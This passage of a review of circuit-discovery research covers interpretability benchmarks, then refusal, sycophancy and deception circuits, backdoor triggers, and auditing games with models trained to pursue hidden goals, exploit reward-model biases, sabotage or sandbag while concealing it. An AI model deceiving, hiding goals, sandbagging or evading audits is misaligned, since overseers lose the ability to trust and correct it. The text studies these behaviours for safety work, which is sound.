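A nearly perfect IOI score is a poor predictor of how a method will do on science questions in the same model, but the results don't show that this is because researchers tuned their methods to IOI. A method tuned to IOI should also do worse on other tasks, yet EAP-IG-activations has a perfect score on arithmetic and does about as well as EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice. On the easy science questions in Gemma, it scores 0.04, the same as EAP-IG-inputs and plain EAP. The failures therefore depend on the combination of model and task. Plain EAP has very little to tune, and its score also worsens between IOI and the harder questions.

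The two tasks differ in several other ways. The IOI training set has 10,000 prompts built from templates, while the harder ARC set has 1,119 questions of varying length and content. Llama answers only 79% of the harder ARC questions correctly, but in IOI it always ranks the right name above the wrong one. Finding the cause would require changing one of these differences at a time, for instance by running the methods on only 1,119 IOI prompts.

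CPR, the score that rewards task performance, is even harder to interpret here. On the harder questions, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set and 0.31 on the private one. Plain EAP falls from 0.82 to 0.26, and random circuits get 0.25 on both. The CMD scores barely change. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because each set has 586 questions from the same source and neither was used to find the circuits. Mueller and colleagues don't discuss the drop. Until someone explains it, the CPR scores in this column are weak evidence for any method.

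### What a good score means in a bigger model

IOI is no harder in larger models as measured by CMD, and EAP with mean ablation improves from 0.29 in GPT-2 small to 0.04 in Llama. But MIB measures circuit size as a share of the model's edges, and Llama has about 1.6 million edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small when counted the same way. The smallest circuit in the test, 0.1% of the edges, therefore has about 32 edges in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in Llama. A circuit with 1% of Llama's edges would have about 16,000, half as many as the whole of GPT-2 small. A method can therefore get an excellent score in Llama even if all the circuits it finds are too large for a person to read.

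A low CMD also doesn't guarantee that a circuit gives the same answers as the model, because CMD compares average logit differences. The best methods get a CMD of 0.04 on the easy science questions in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues extracted circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges for the same model and task. These circuits reproduced Gemma's right answers more often than its wrong ones. The gap was 15 to 21 percentage points even after the researchers matched the prompts by how narrowly Gemma had chosen its answer.

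They also tried the harder questions in Gemma, a combination that MIB leaves out because the model is right only about 60% of the time. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors made up 38% of the prompts they used to find this circuit, so a lack of examples alone can't explain the gap. MIB generally includes a task only if the model gets at least 75% of it right, so its "harder tasks" are harder than IOI but still ones the model can mostly do.

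### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP competition in 2025 gave other teams a chance to improve on these baselines. As Arad and colleagues describe, the three teams in the circuit track worked on different parts of the problem:

- Nikankin and colleagues, besides the changes to edge selection described earlier, replaced the usual step-by-step construction of the circuit with an optimisation over the whole graph.
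- Another team scored complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.
- Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their own *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, combined existing methods. They averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which they started from EAP-IG's scores instead of from scratch.

The new entries had little room to improve on IOI. The best baseline CMD among the attribution methods was 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, and the best new entries reached 0.02 and 0.01. Even the 0.01 improvement in GPT-2 small is uncertain, because the baseline figures in Arad and colleagues' comparison match those MIB reports for the public test prompts, while the new entries ran on the private ones.

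The rules also kept attention on IOI, which was the task in two of the three combinations that every team had to enter (in GPT-2 small and Qwen). The third was multiple choice in Qwen. On these three, Mondorf and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.03 for both EAP-IG-inputs and their best ensemble, but the ensemble raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the ensemble's circuits are further from the model's own behaviour. The increase came partly from the team choosing the settings for Edge Pruning by minimising CMD minus CPR, which rewards a higher CPR.

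The entries were less consistent outside IOI in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the method that scores whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, much like exact edge patching. The edge selection method matched or nearly matched the baselines on most tasks, but on multiple choice in Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

No team submitted results for the science questions in Llama, the part of the benchmark with the most room for improvement. The ensembles and the path method covered only the three required combinations, and the edge selection method covered nine of the eleven. Arad and colleagues warn that a missing result doesn't necessarily reflect how much computing a method needs. A team may have had too little memory or too few GPUs before the deadline. Mueller and colleagues' own baselines are the only methods whose gaps were clearly caused by running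 time and memory.

### A much higher score on the leaderboard

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report that their method, MAttr, had taken first place by September 2026 with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a single ranking of all the components, using one training run to cover every circuit size. At each training step, it picks a size at random, largely preserves that many top-ranked components, pushes the rest towards their counterfactual activations, and adjusts the ranking to improve the output.

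The score is an average CPR, and a circuit that behaved exactly like the full model would score 1. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means the circuits are on average at least 4.6 away from the full model, further than a random selection of edges would be. This happens because training maximizes the logit difference, with no penalty for exceeding the full model's. Arora and colleagues list this as a flaw of CPR.

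To compare with JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used circuits released by Arora and colleagues, which consist of whole nodes instead of edges. The total they report for these circuits works out to an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with around 0.73 for Mueller and colleagues' random edges.

The method has strengths that don't depend on overshooting. It beat JuntaLearner on faithfulness even when the score gave no credit above 1. Arora and colleagues also propose their own measure, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits, and their method does well on it. The method may therefore be a good way to find a small set of components that can do a task, but the 5.6 is not evidence that it finds how the full model does the task.

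### Larger models without an answer key

The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters. Researchers have studied larger models, but mostly one behaviour at a time and without a reference circuit for comparison.

In an early attempt, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They asked how the model picks the letter for the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has worked out that answer. At this size, they could still do much of the manual analysis that Wang and colleagues had done on GPT-2 small. Using activation patching and attention patterns, they found a small set of heads and MLP layers that directly affect the output, including heads that attend to the correct letter.

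The tools for locating components worked in a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small, but explaining those heads was harder. The heads seemed to use a signal for an item's place in a list, such as "second", and the researchers could discard most of the information the heads read without hurting performance on ordinary questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The study also did not examine how Chinchilla knows the answers, which MIB's science questions largely leave out for Llama too.

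Bhaskar and colleagues instead used an automated method, which learns a mask over the model's edges, to study how CodeLlama-13B evaluates logical expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". They found one circuit for prompts that explain the task and another for prompts that give worked examples. The circuits have roughly 1,000 and 1,500 of the model's 3.88 million edges, and each performs almost as well as the full model. They share 653 edges, about 63% of the smaller circuit, while two random circuits of these sizes would probably share none. This is good evidence that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. It also shows that learned masks can produce small circuits in a model of this size. However, the task is still a template with two possible answers, and there is no known circuit to compare against to check whether these are the right edges.

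Tests of Anthropic's attribution graphs come closest to ordinary use of a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that breaks the layers' activity into more interpretable features, then traced how these features affect one another on a single prompt. In one graph, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas become active and then contribute to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

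Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged the graphs themselves. Without an answer key, a satisfying graph could still be wrong or leave out important steps. Experiments such as the one with California provide stronger evidence than a graph that looks sensible, because they test particular claims. But they don't test the hundreds of other connections in a graph, and they can't reveal parts of the computation that the substitute model misses. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does.

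Some of the findings can be checked in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the state capital example in Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of a trained substitute. It describes small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and changing their activity changes the answer. The state therefore appears as an intermediate step in two models, each studied with a different method. This makes the general account more believable, though it doesn't confirm any particular edge in the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

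## Applying the methods to refusal, sycophancy and lying

Like IOI, the state capital example ends in one word that is either right or wrong. Safety researchers mostly want to explain less tidy behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, lying, and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy). A refusal can take one sentence or three paragraphs, and an answer can flatter someone without containing anything false. In 2026 several groups applied circuit discovery or related methods to such behaviours. IOI provides a one-token answer, a clean counterfactual, a fixed answer length and an answer key, and these groups had to find substitutes for all four.

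### Substitutes for what IOI provides

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, study refusal and sycophancy in the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of their measures of refusal is the log-odds that the answer begins with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" in "I can't help with that". This measure uses a single position, so a discovery method can treat it like the logit difference. But an answer can begin like a refusal and still give help, so they also have the model write answers and use a second model, WildGuard, to label each one as a refusal or not. For sycophancy, GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers from 0 to 100. It is the only judge, and there are no human ratings to check its scores against.

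A clean counterfactual is harder to find. Changing "bomb" to "bench" in a request removes the danger but also changes the subject, so patching would pick up components that only deal with explosives or furniture. One alternative is to keep the question and change an instruction, for instance from "flatter the user" to "be frank". *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) keeps the wording and changes only whether the user's stated belief is true. A third option is to leave the prompt alone and alter the model's activations directly. The prompts then match exactly, but the model would never produce the altered run by itself.

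Answers of different lengths don't line up token by token, so Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu give two versions of the model the same preceding text and compare each version's most likely next token. After "Your plan is", one version's top token might be "brilliant" and the other's "risky" (an invented example). They measure the difference between those two tokens' logits and drop any position where both versions have the same top token. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in reasoning models, uses sampling instead. It cuts the model's reasoning off at a given sentence, generates many continuations from there, and records the share that end in deception.

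Researchers studying refusal, sycophancy and lying have no known circuit to check their results against, and no other test replaces one. They compare the circuits they find with random ones of the same size, which shows that the chosen edges matter more than most, but not that they are the right ones.

### Refusal: 699 edges for part of the path

Earlier researchers had found that the strength of one internal signal strongly affects whether a model refuses. The signal is the amount of an activation that lies along a particular direction, which is a single number at each token position. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu split the search at the layer where they measured this signal. They used EAP-IG to find both a *reconstruction circuit* of earlier edges that produce the signal and a *transmission circuit* of later edges that carry a change in the signal to the output.

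They counted a circuit as faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the difference between the normal run and the altered one. They also measured necessity, which reverses the test by ablating only the circuit:

necessity = (m(model) − m(model without the circuit)) / (m(model) − m(altered model))

A value of 100% means that ablating the circuit alone does as much damage as the full alteration.

For the reconstruction circuit, the altered run used the same harmful prompt but lacked the refusal signal. Every edge had to lie on a complete path from the input to the signal. The circuit needed only 699 of 260,956 possible edges, and on 64 new prompts it had a faithfulness of 98.8% and a necessity of 93.9%.

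This circuit is very small for a model of this size. It rebuilds a signal that the researchers had removed, but it doesn't explain how the model decides to refuse. Both runs contain the same harmful request, so a component that recognises the harm may behave the same way in both, and patching it would then have no effect. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that the circuit doesn't show how the signal normally forms from the input.

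The researchers also tested written answers, but with a different set of edges. They used the 3,000 with the highest scores, not all of which lie on complete paths. The model refused 93.8% of the harmful requests normally and 6.3% without the signal. It refused 95.3% when only the 3,000 edges kept their normal values, and 20.3% when the researchers ablated only those edges.

Another experiment checked whether these edges act through the signal or in some other way. Ablating them lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating random sets of the same size left it above 4.5. The researchers then restored the signal and nothing else, and the log-odds rose to 4.10. The share of the loss that this recovered is

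(4.10 + 9.73) / (4.94 + 9.73) ≈ 94%

So nearly all of the edges' effect on the start of the answer passes through one number per token.

A circuit that runs from the input to the answer has to be much larger. The researchers joined the 699 edges to 10,000 later ones, which made the circuit about 15 times as large and gave a faithfulness of 85.6%, just above their pass mark. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connected edges to do about as well. In written answers, the refusal rate was 90.6% with the joined circuit, 98.4% with the full model and 51.6% with a direct circuit of the same size as the joined one. Splitting the search at a known signal seems to help, at least for refusal. These rates shouldn't be compared across experiments, because removing the signal left refusal at 6.3% in the earlier test and 31.3% in this one.

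### Carrying a change and producing a behaviour

The transmission circuits are for steering, which means strengthening or weakening a signal while the model generates text. The refusal circuit has 8,000 edges and the sycophancy circuit has 2,998, each about 4% of the candidate edges. The table shows the results when steering could act only through the circuit, and when it could act through everything except the circuit.

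| Condition | Refusal rate | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% | 80.2 |
| Full steering | 3.1% | 38.7 |
| Steering only through the circuit | 9.4% | 39.4 |
| Steering only through a random circuit | 98.4% | 79.7 |
| Steering with the circuit blocked | 98.4% | 80.0 |
| Steering with a random circuit blocked | 7.8% | 37.0 |

These are very clear results, and it would be easy to conclude that the 2,998 edges are the model's sycophancy circuit. They may not be. Suppose that a model's agreement with the user is

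a + 3b

where a is the signal that researchers steer and b is something else in the model (the formula and numbers are invented). An instruction to flatter the user raises a from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 2, so agreement rises from 0 to 7. Steering a up to 7 while b stays at 0 has the same result. A circuit containing only the path from a to the output would reproduce the whole effect of steering, for a faithfulness of 1. But it would reproduce only a seventh of the effect of the instruction, because the rest goes through b.

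Sycophancy in Qwen seems to work a little like this. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran the model on the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. They measured how much more probability the model assigned to a stored sycophantic answer than to a stored normal one, then replaced some or all of one layer's activations in the sycophantic run with those from the other run. Replacing only the signal removed 29.7% of the instruction's effect, replacing everything except the signal removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. The signal does affect sycophancy, but most of what the instruction changes is outside the signal.

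The 94% for refusal came from removing a signal and putting it back, while the 29.7% for sycophancy came from changing an instruction. Because the tests differ, these figures aren't enough to conclude that refusal is simple and sycophancy complicated. Refusal might look less simple if the researchers compared requests that the model refuses with similar ones that it answers.

### The search for a small sycophancy circuit

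The researchers also looked for the earlier edges that produce the sycophancy signal. They studied one version of the signal in the prompt and another in the response.

| What the circuit had to reproduce | Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt signal, without requiring complete paths | 3,000 | 103.0% |
| Prompt signal, with complete paths | 16,451 | 101.3% |
| Response signal, without requiring complete paths | 3,000 | 97.9% |
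| Response signal, with complete paths | 14,656 | 77.1% |
| Effect of the instruction on the answer | 9,776 | 16.9% |
| Effect of the instruction on the answer | 99,979 | 76.8% |

The two circuits with 3,000 edges score very well, but they include edges right next to the signal and leave out the paths that lead there from the input. An edge that delivers the signal at the last step will score well without explaining where the signal came from. When the researchers required complete paths, they found no small circuit that both passed the 85% mark and strongly changed the judged sycophancy of written answers. The evidence on written answers is limited, since they tested the smaller connected circuits on only eight questions.

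The last two rows come closest to the question a safety researcher would ask. Ablating the 9,776 edges lowered the sycophancy score from 82.0 to 20.4, about as low as when the model was instructed not to be sycophantic. But keeping only those edges gave a score of 27.4, so the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. It took 99,979 edges to keep the score at 75.1, and a circuit that large doesn't explain much.

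An ablation result can be misleading by itself, because it is easier to find a few edges whose removal greatly lowers the score than to find the mechanism. Ablating a much smaller set of 50 edges lowered the score from 80.2 to 45.9, compared with 72.0 for a random set, but those 50 edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response signal.

The study also covers just one model, which was instructed to be sycophantic. That model may be using its general ability to follow instructions, so the components it uses could differ from those in a model that flatters without being asked.

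### Whether sycophancy and lying share a circuit

Pandey studies sycophancy that no instruction asks for. When a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, it may have missed the error, or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway. Pandey argues that it registers the error, and that the same attention heads are involved in sycophancy and lying. The study covers twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a later version of one of them. It uses three main tasks:

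- **Sycophancy:** the user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?"
- **"Factual lying":** the model says whether a statement is true or false.
- **Instructed lying:** the prompt tells the model to assert a wrong answer, and a control prompt asks for honesty.

The name of the second task is confusing because the model is judging a statement that may be false, not trying to deceive anyone.

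For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output differed between the two kinds of prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for judging statements had 13 in common, where chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads. Instructed lying is the only task in which the model is supposed to say something false. Its overlap with sycophancy was lower in most of the seven models tested, and ranged from 25% to 74%.

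This overlap is weaker evidence than it appears. Sycophancy and factual lying both compare wrong answers with right ones, so any head that responds to wrong answers will rank high on both lists. In one of Pandey's controls, another task that involved judging correctness also shared 13 of 15 heads with sycophancy, but only 5 were shared when that judgement was removed. The ranking also measures how active the heads are, not what effect they have. When Pandey patched heads one at a time, the top 15 for sycophancy and lying still shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

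Path patching gives better support in two models. Across 275 edges in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on sycophancy and on judging statements correlated at 0.993. In Phi-4, a model from another company, the correlations between the three tasks were 0.988 to 0.995. A few edges with very large effects can produce correlations this high even if the effects of the other edges differ between tasks, but the result at least shows that the most important edges are similar.

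In one experiment, Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But the result counts against a circuit that both tasks depend on, because accuracy should have fallen if the model relied on these heads to tell true statements from false ones. The model must have some other way of judging statements.

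Other models complicate the picture further:

- In Qwen3-8B, setting the shared heads to zero lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. Accuracy stayed at 50%, but that is what guessing would give, so it can't show that the model kept its knowledge.
- In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect. The change was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to 17. Pandey suggests that other heads take over, which is possible, but the result would look the same if the model hardly relied on these heads.
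- Restoring the heads' normal outputs recovered about 13% of the difference between prompts in two 70-billion-parameter models. Random heads recovered less than 1%. Pandey calls the shared heads "causally sufficient" at this size, but 13% leaves most of the effect unexplained.
- In Phi-4, one head was enough to produce 41% sycophancy when all the others were ablated. The full model is sycophantic only 1% of the time, so this circuit behaves nothing like the model.

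The evidence supports the first half of the title better than the second. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, but Pandey could train a simple classifier on its activations to separate wrong opinions from right ones. The same classifier separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. So the activations contain information about the error while the model is agreeing with it. This may not count as knowing, and Pandey doesn't claim that the model knows or intends anything in the human sense. The classifier did much worse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an AUROC of 0.61, and Pandey says that even the better scores are too low for a working lie detector.

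Pandey also argues that safety training hides the circuit without removing it. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base model. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, but the number of shared heads only fell from 57 to 51 out of 72. But a model also has to detect users' errors to correct them, so heads that respond to errors should remain after this kind of training, whether or not any tendency to flatter does.

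### Deception and backdoors

*The Point of No Return* uses five test environments whose rules determine whether an answer is deceptive, so researchers don't have to decide case by case. The environments give models a strategic reason to deceive but don't instruct them to. In each of four reasoning models, patching fewer than 10% of the attention heads made the model less likely to commit to deceiving. This also worked in environments that weren't used to choose the heads, which is a stronger test than most safety circuits have had. But 10% of the heads can still be a hundred or more in a large model, and although the finding shows where researchers can interfere with the behaviour, it doesn't explain what each head does.

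*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses learned features as nodes. Ten features related to deception had positive connections with one another, and two of them, for obscuring information and for secrets, were by far the best connected. When the experimenters steered against deception, this pair scored 100%, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs of the other eight. Steering towards deception was much less effective, with 17.3% for this pair and 3.7% for the others. The connections helped to identify an effective pair, but the pair is probably only part of the cause of deception, since steering with it suppressed deception much more reliably than it produced it.

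Backdoors offer a cleaner counterfactual. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The experimenter knows the trigger and can remove it, much like changing a name in an IOI prompt. Two studies use a harmless version, in which a trigger makes a model continue English text in French or German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters form a representation of the trigger in the first quarter of their layers. The models also use some of the heads involved for ordinary French and German. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse existing components, so someone looking for a separate "backdoor circuit" could miss it.

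*LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes detecting a trigger from acting on it. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language of the answer. Ablating other features, in the residual stream, could stop the model from switching language, and some features could cause the switch without any trigger. A monitor might need only the detecting features, but an explanation of the behaviour must include both kinds and the path between them.

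### Models with a hidden goal

Planting a behaviour also allows a different kind of test, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team has to find out what it is. The first team knows the goal but not the circuit behind it. In InterpBench's models, by contrast, both the task and the circuit are known.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in 2025. Their model exploited biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, it had learned that these programs give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It had also learned not to reveal what it was doing. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the model's goal.

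Human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that Anthropic researchers built so that the game could be repeated. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents. They report that the interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. But they also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

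Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. Methods that use only the model's text failed almost completely. With a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found one feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or adding unnecessary decimals. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what to look for. They are unsure whether it would have helped someone who didn't.

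AuditBench is the largest comparison of tools so far. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with each of the three best tools. All three have a helper model write many varied prompts, and none examines the tested model's internals.

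Tools that look inside the model did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points in models with stronger training against confessing. Even when a tool found good evidence, the agent could fail to use it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

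None of the tools in AuditBench is a circuit discovery method. The ones that work on a model's internals are steering, sparse autoencoders, reading the model's early guesses at the next word from a middle layer, and a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Circuit analysis doesn't appear in an Anthropic audit from January 2026 either. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Using about 2,100 automatically generated test conversations, the auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so this was easier than finding a secret goal.

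Conversation may not be enough in harder cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. *AuditBench* reports that access to the models' text alone was not enough in that game. Internal tools might therefore help, though circuit discovery would not necessarily be one of them.

Circuit discovery is absent because it has to start from a known behaviour, which an auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't have. Once the auditor suspects something, such as a preference for one country, a circuit could help show whether a single mechanism produces many odd answers. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in the reward-model game when they traced how features for the biases led to particular biased answers. They already knew the goal, so their work shows that circuits can help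 explain a hidden goal but doesn't test whether circuits can help find one.

Hidden-goal games are also unrealistic in their own way, because researchers planted these behaviours through narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

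### Questions to ask about a claimed safety circuit

A reader who comes across a "refusal circuit" or a "deception circuit" can learn a lot from the answers to these questions:

1. What did the researchers compare? A circuit found by steering explains the steering. To explain ordinary behaviour, they need to compare prompts on which the model behaves differently by itself.
2. Did the model show the behaviour unprompted, or did an instruction tell it to flatter or lie?
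3. Does the task match its name? For lying, the model should assert something false that it answers correctly when asked neutrally.
4. Does the circuit run from the input to the answer, or does it start or stop at an internal signal?
5. Did the researchers test complete written answers, and did they use the same circuit as in the headline result?
6. Is the circuit enough to produce the behaviour, and does the behaviour disappear without it? A small set of edges can pass the second test and fail the first.
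7. Does the circuit produce about as much of the behaviour as the full model, or far more?
8. Does ablating the circuit have the same effect in every model, and in the direction that the explanation predicts?
9. If the researchers say that other abilities survived, were those abilities better than chance to begin with?
10. If an AI model judged the answers, do human readers agree with it?
11. Did the circuit help anyone discover the behaviour, or did they already know about it?

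## Deciding whether to keep working on toy tasks

Discovery methods score well on toy tasks, but they have so far contributed little to finding hidden goals or sabotage in larger models. Researchers and funders have to decide whether to continue with toy tasks, move to tests tied to a safety problem, or add harder tasks to the existing benchmarks. People use "toy" both for very small models and for tasks whose solution a person can easily guess, and an argument against one doesn't always apply to the other.

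### What a failure on a known circuit proves

Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method which fails on such tiny models won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art one. If they are right, a bad score would be a reason to drop a method before anyone tries it on a large model, though a good score would prove little.

Rejecting methods that fail on a known circuit makes sense only if the small model is easier in every way that matters to the method. The MIB results of Mueller and colleagues allow a rough check. Two methods did worse than random on the known circuit. One of them, attribution patching on nodes, also did badly on the trained models, as expected. The other, exact edge patching, would have been rejected too, but it had the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small.

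The argument doesn't fit one of the two cases, but that isn't enough to refute it, especially since the two models were scored with different measures. The case that does fit is also doubtful evidence, because MIB counts edges in a way that puts node methods at a disadvantage on the trained models, whether or not they find the right parts.

A semi-synthetic model can also be hard for reasons that don't apply to trained models. Plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench, possibly because the gradients there are very small, yet it has one of the best scores on the harder science questions in Llama. Conmy and colleagues' OR gate is a fairer test, because the backup heads in GPT-2 small cause similar trouble, so a failure there should count against a method. Failing on an easy model isn't enough reason to discard a method until researchers have ruled out unusual gradients as the cause. Gupta and colleagues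 themselves say that results on models with one circuit each may not represent results on larger models.

Tests with known answers have nevertheless exposed failures that other scores hid. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Sparse autoencoders had already given disappointing results in practical tests, so the artificial data did not predict the problem, but it did point to a likely cause that would have been hard to establish without knowing the true features.

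Shared tasks help in a similar way. Geng and colleagues needed many circuits for the same tasks to discover that faithfulness can be higher for the worse of two circuits. Mueller and colleagues point out that before MIB, researchers usually compared a new method with older ones using tests they had devised for that comparison.

### Small models as a route to a general theory

In other sciences, simple cases have often led to theories that apply far more widely, as Mendel's pea plants did for heredity. The same could happen with neural networks. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks, as test cases for fully understanding networks. ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding these models. It argues that people probably need to find models with a few hundred parameters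 easy to understand before they can understand one with billions.

These models are small, but gradient descent found their solutions, so there is no program to look up, and the tasks do not seem to have made the models easy to explain. ARC's argument therefore supports work on very small models. It gives much less support to another study of IOI, because a list of the heads that take part in IOI is far from the complete understanding ARC has in mind.

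Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, thinks this kind of research already has good measures of progress. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) says that sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks roughly as complex as IOI, whereas the IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. The next step would be an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, whose recurring patterns could help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. The comparison with IOI favors the sparse models, because Gao's team trained new models to be simple, while Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing one.

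One reader of Gao's post doubted that the goal is achievable. A large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and any explanation of one part could be wrong because of structure elsewhere. The reader asked what still separates the ambitious programme from a practical one if researchers settle for explanations that are merely more reliable than the alternatives.

### Tasks chosen because they were easy to study

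Convenience has influenced the choice of tasks in this field from early on. Redwood Research, the lab that ran the IOI study, asked the public to help it find more behaviours of GPT-2 small to explain, and gave IOI and completing acronyms as examples. The lab started with a model and a way of studying it, then looked for behaviours that suited them. Researchers still use both examples as test tasks in 2026.

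Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that toy tasks let researchers skip the hardest part of explaining a mechanism, which is coming up with a good hypothesis about it. For IOI or for addition in a one-layer model, a person can do this easily. But people use neural networks for problems they don't know how to program, so the dangerous failures of advanced systems probably won't have mechanisms that anyone can easily guess. Success on the easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method could explain those failures.

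Casper also objected that the best-known studies didn't explain how they had chosen their tasks or why the tasks mattered for safety. This leaves room for selection. If a team looks at twenty behaviours and writes up the tidiest, the method will seem to work better than it does. (The sentence about Charlie's birthday, which the IOI algorithm gets wrong, was one of Casper's examples.)

A guess about how a model does a task can be wrong even when the task is simple. People adding two-digit numbers on paper carry a one, so Mueller and colleagues looked for a "carry" signal in two language models. Suppose a model is adding 17 and 25, which requires a carry, and the experimenter replaces the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the guess is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2 2B, the answers changed as predicted no more often than chance. In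 Llama-3.1 8B, the best method reached 65% at its best layer, which the researchers call only a faint sign of success. The models may have no carry signal, or they may have one in a form the methods can't detect.

Part of Casper's criticism doesn't apply to discovery algorithms such as ACDC and EAP, which search for edges without a hypothesis. However, they return a list of edges, and someone still has to work out what those edges do. Casper thought automating this step was the only kind of mechanistic work safety researchers should prioritise. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes automating this step by training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. The assistant would have to pass what it learned through a short list of concepts that people can inspect.

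Casper accepted that exploratory work on toy problems is needed and wanted it to continue, but he didn't want it to take up most of the field's effort. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he gave three reasons for moving towards applications: powerful AI may arrive soon, the field has focused too much on basic understanding, and applied work makes it easier to tell whether anyone is making progress.

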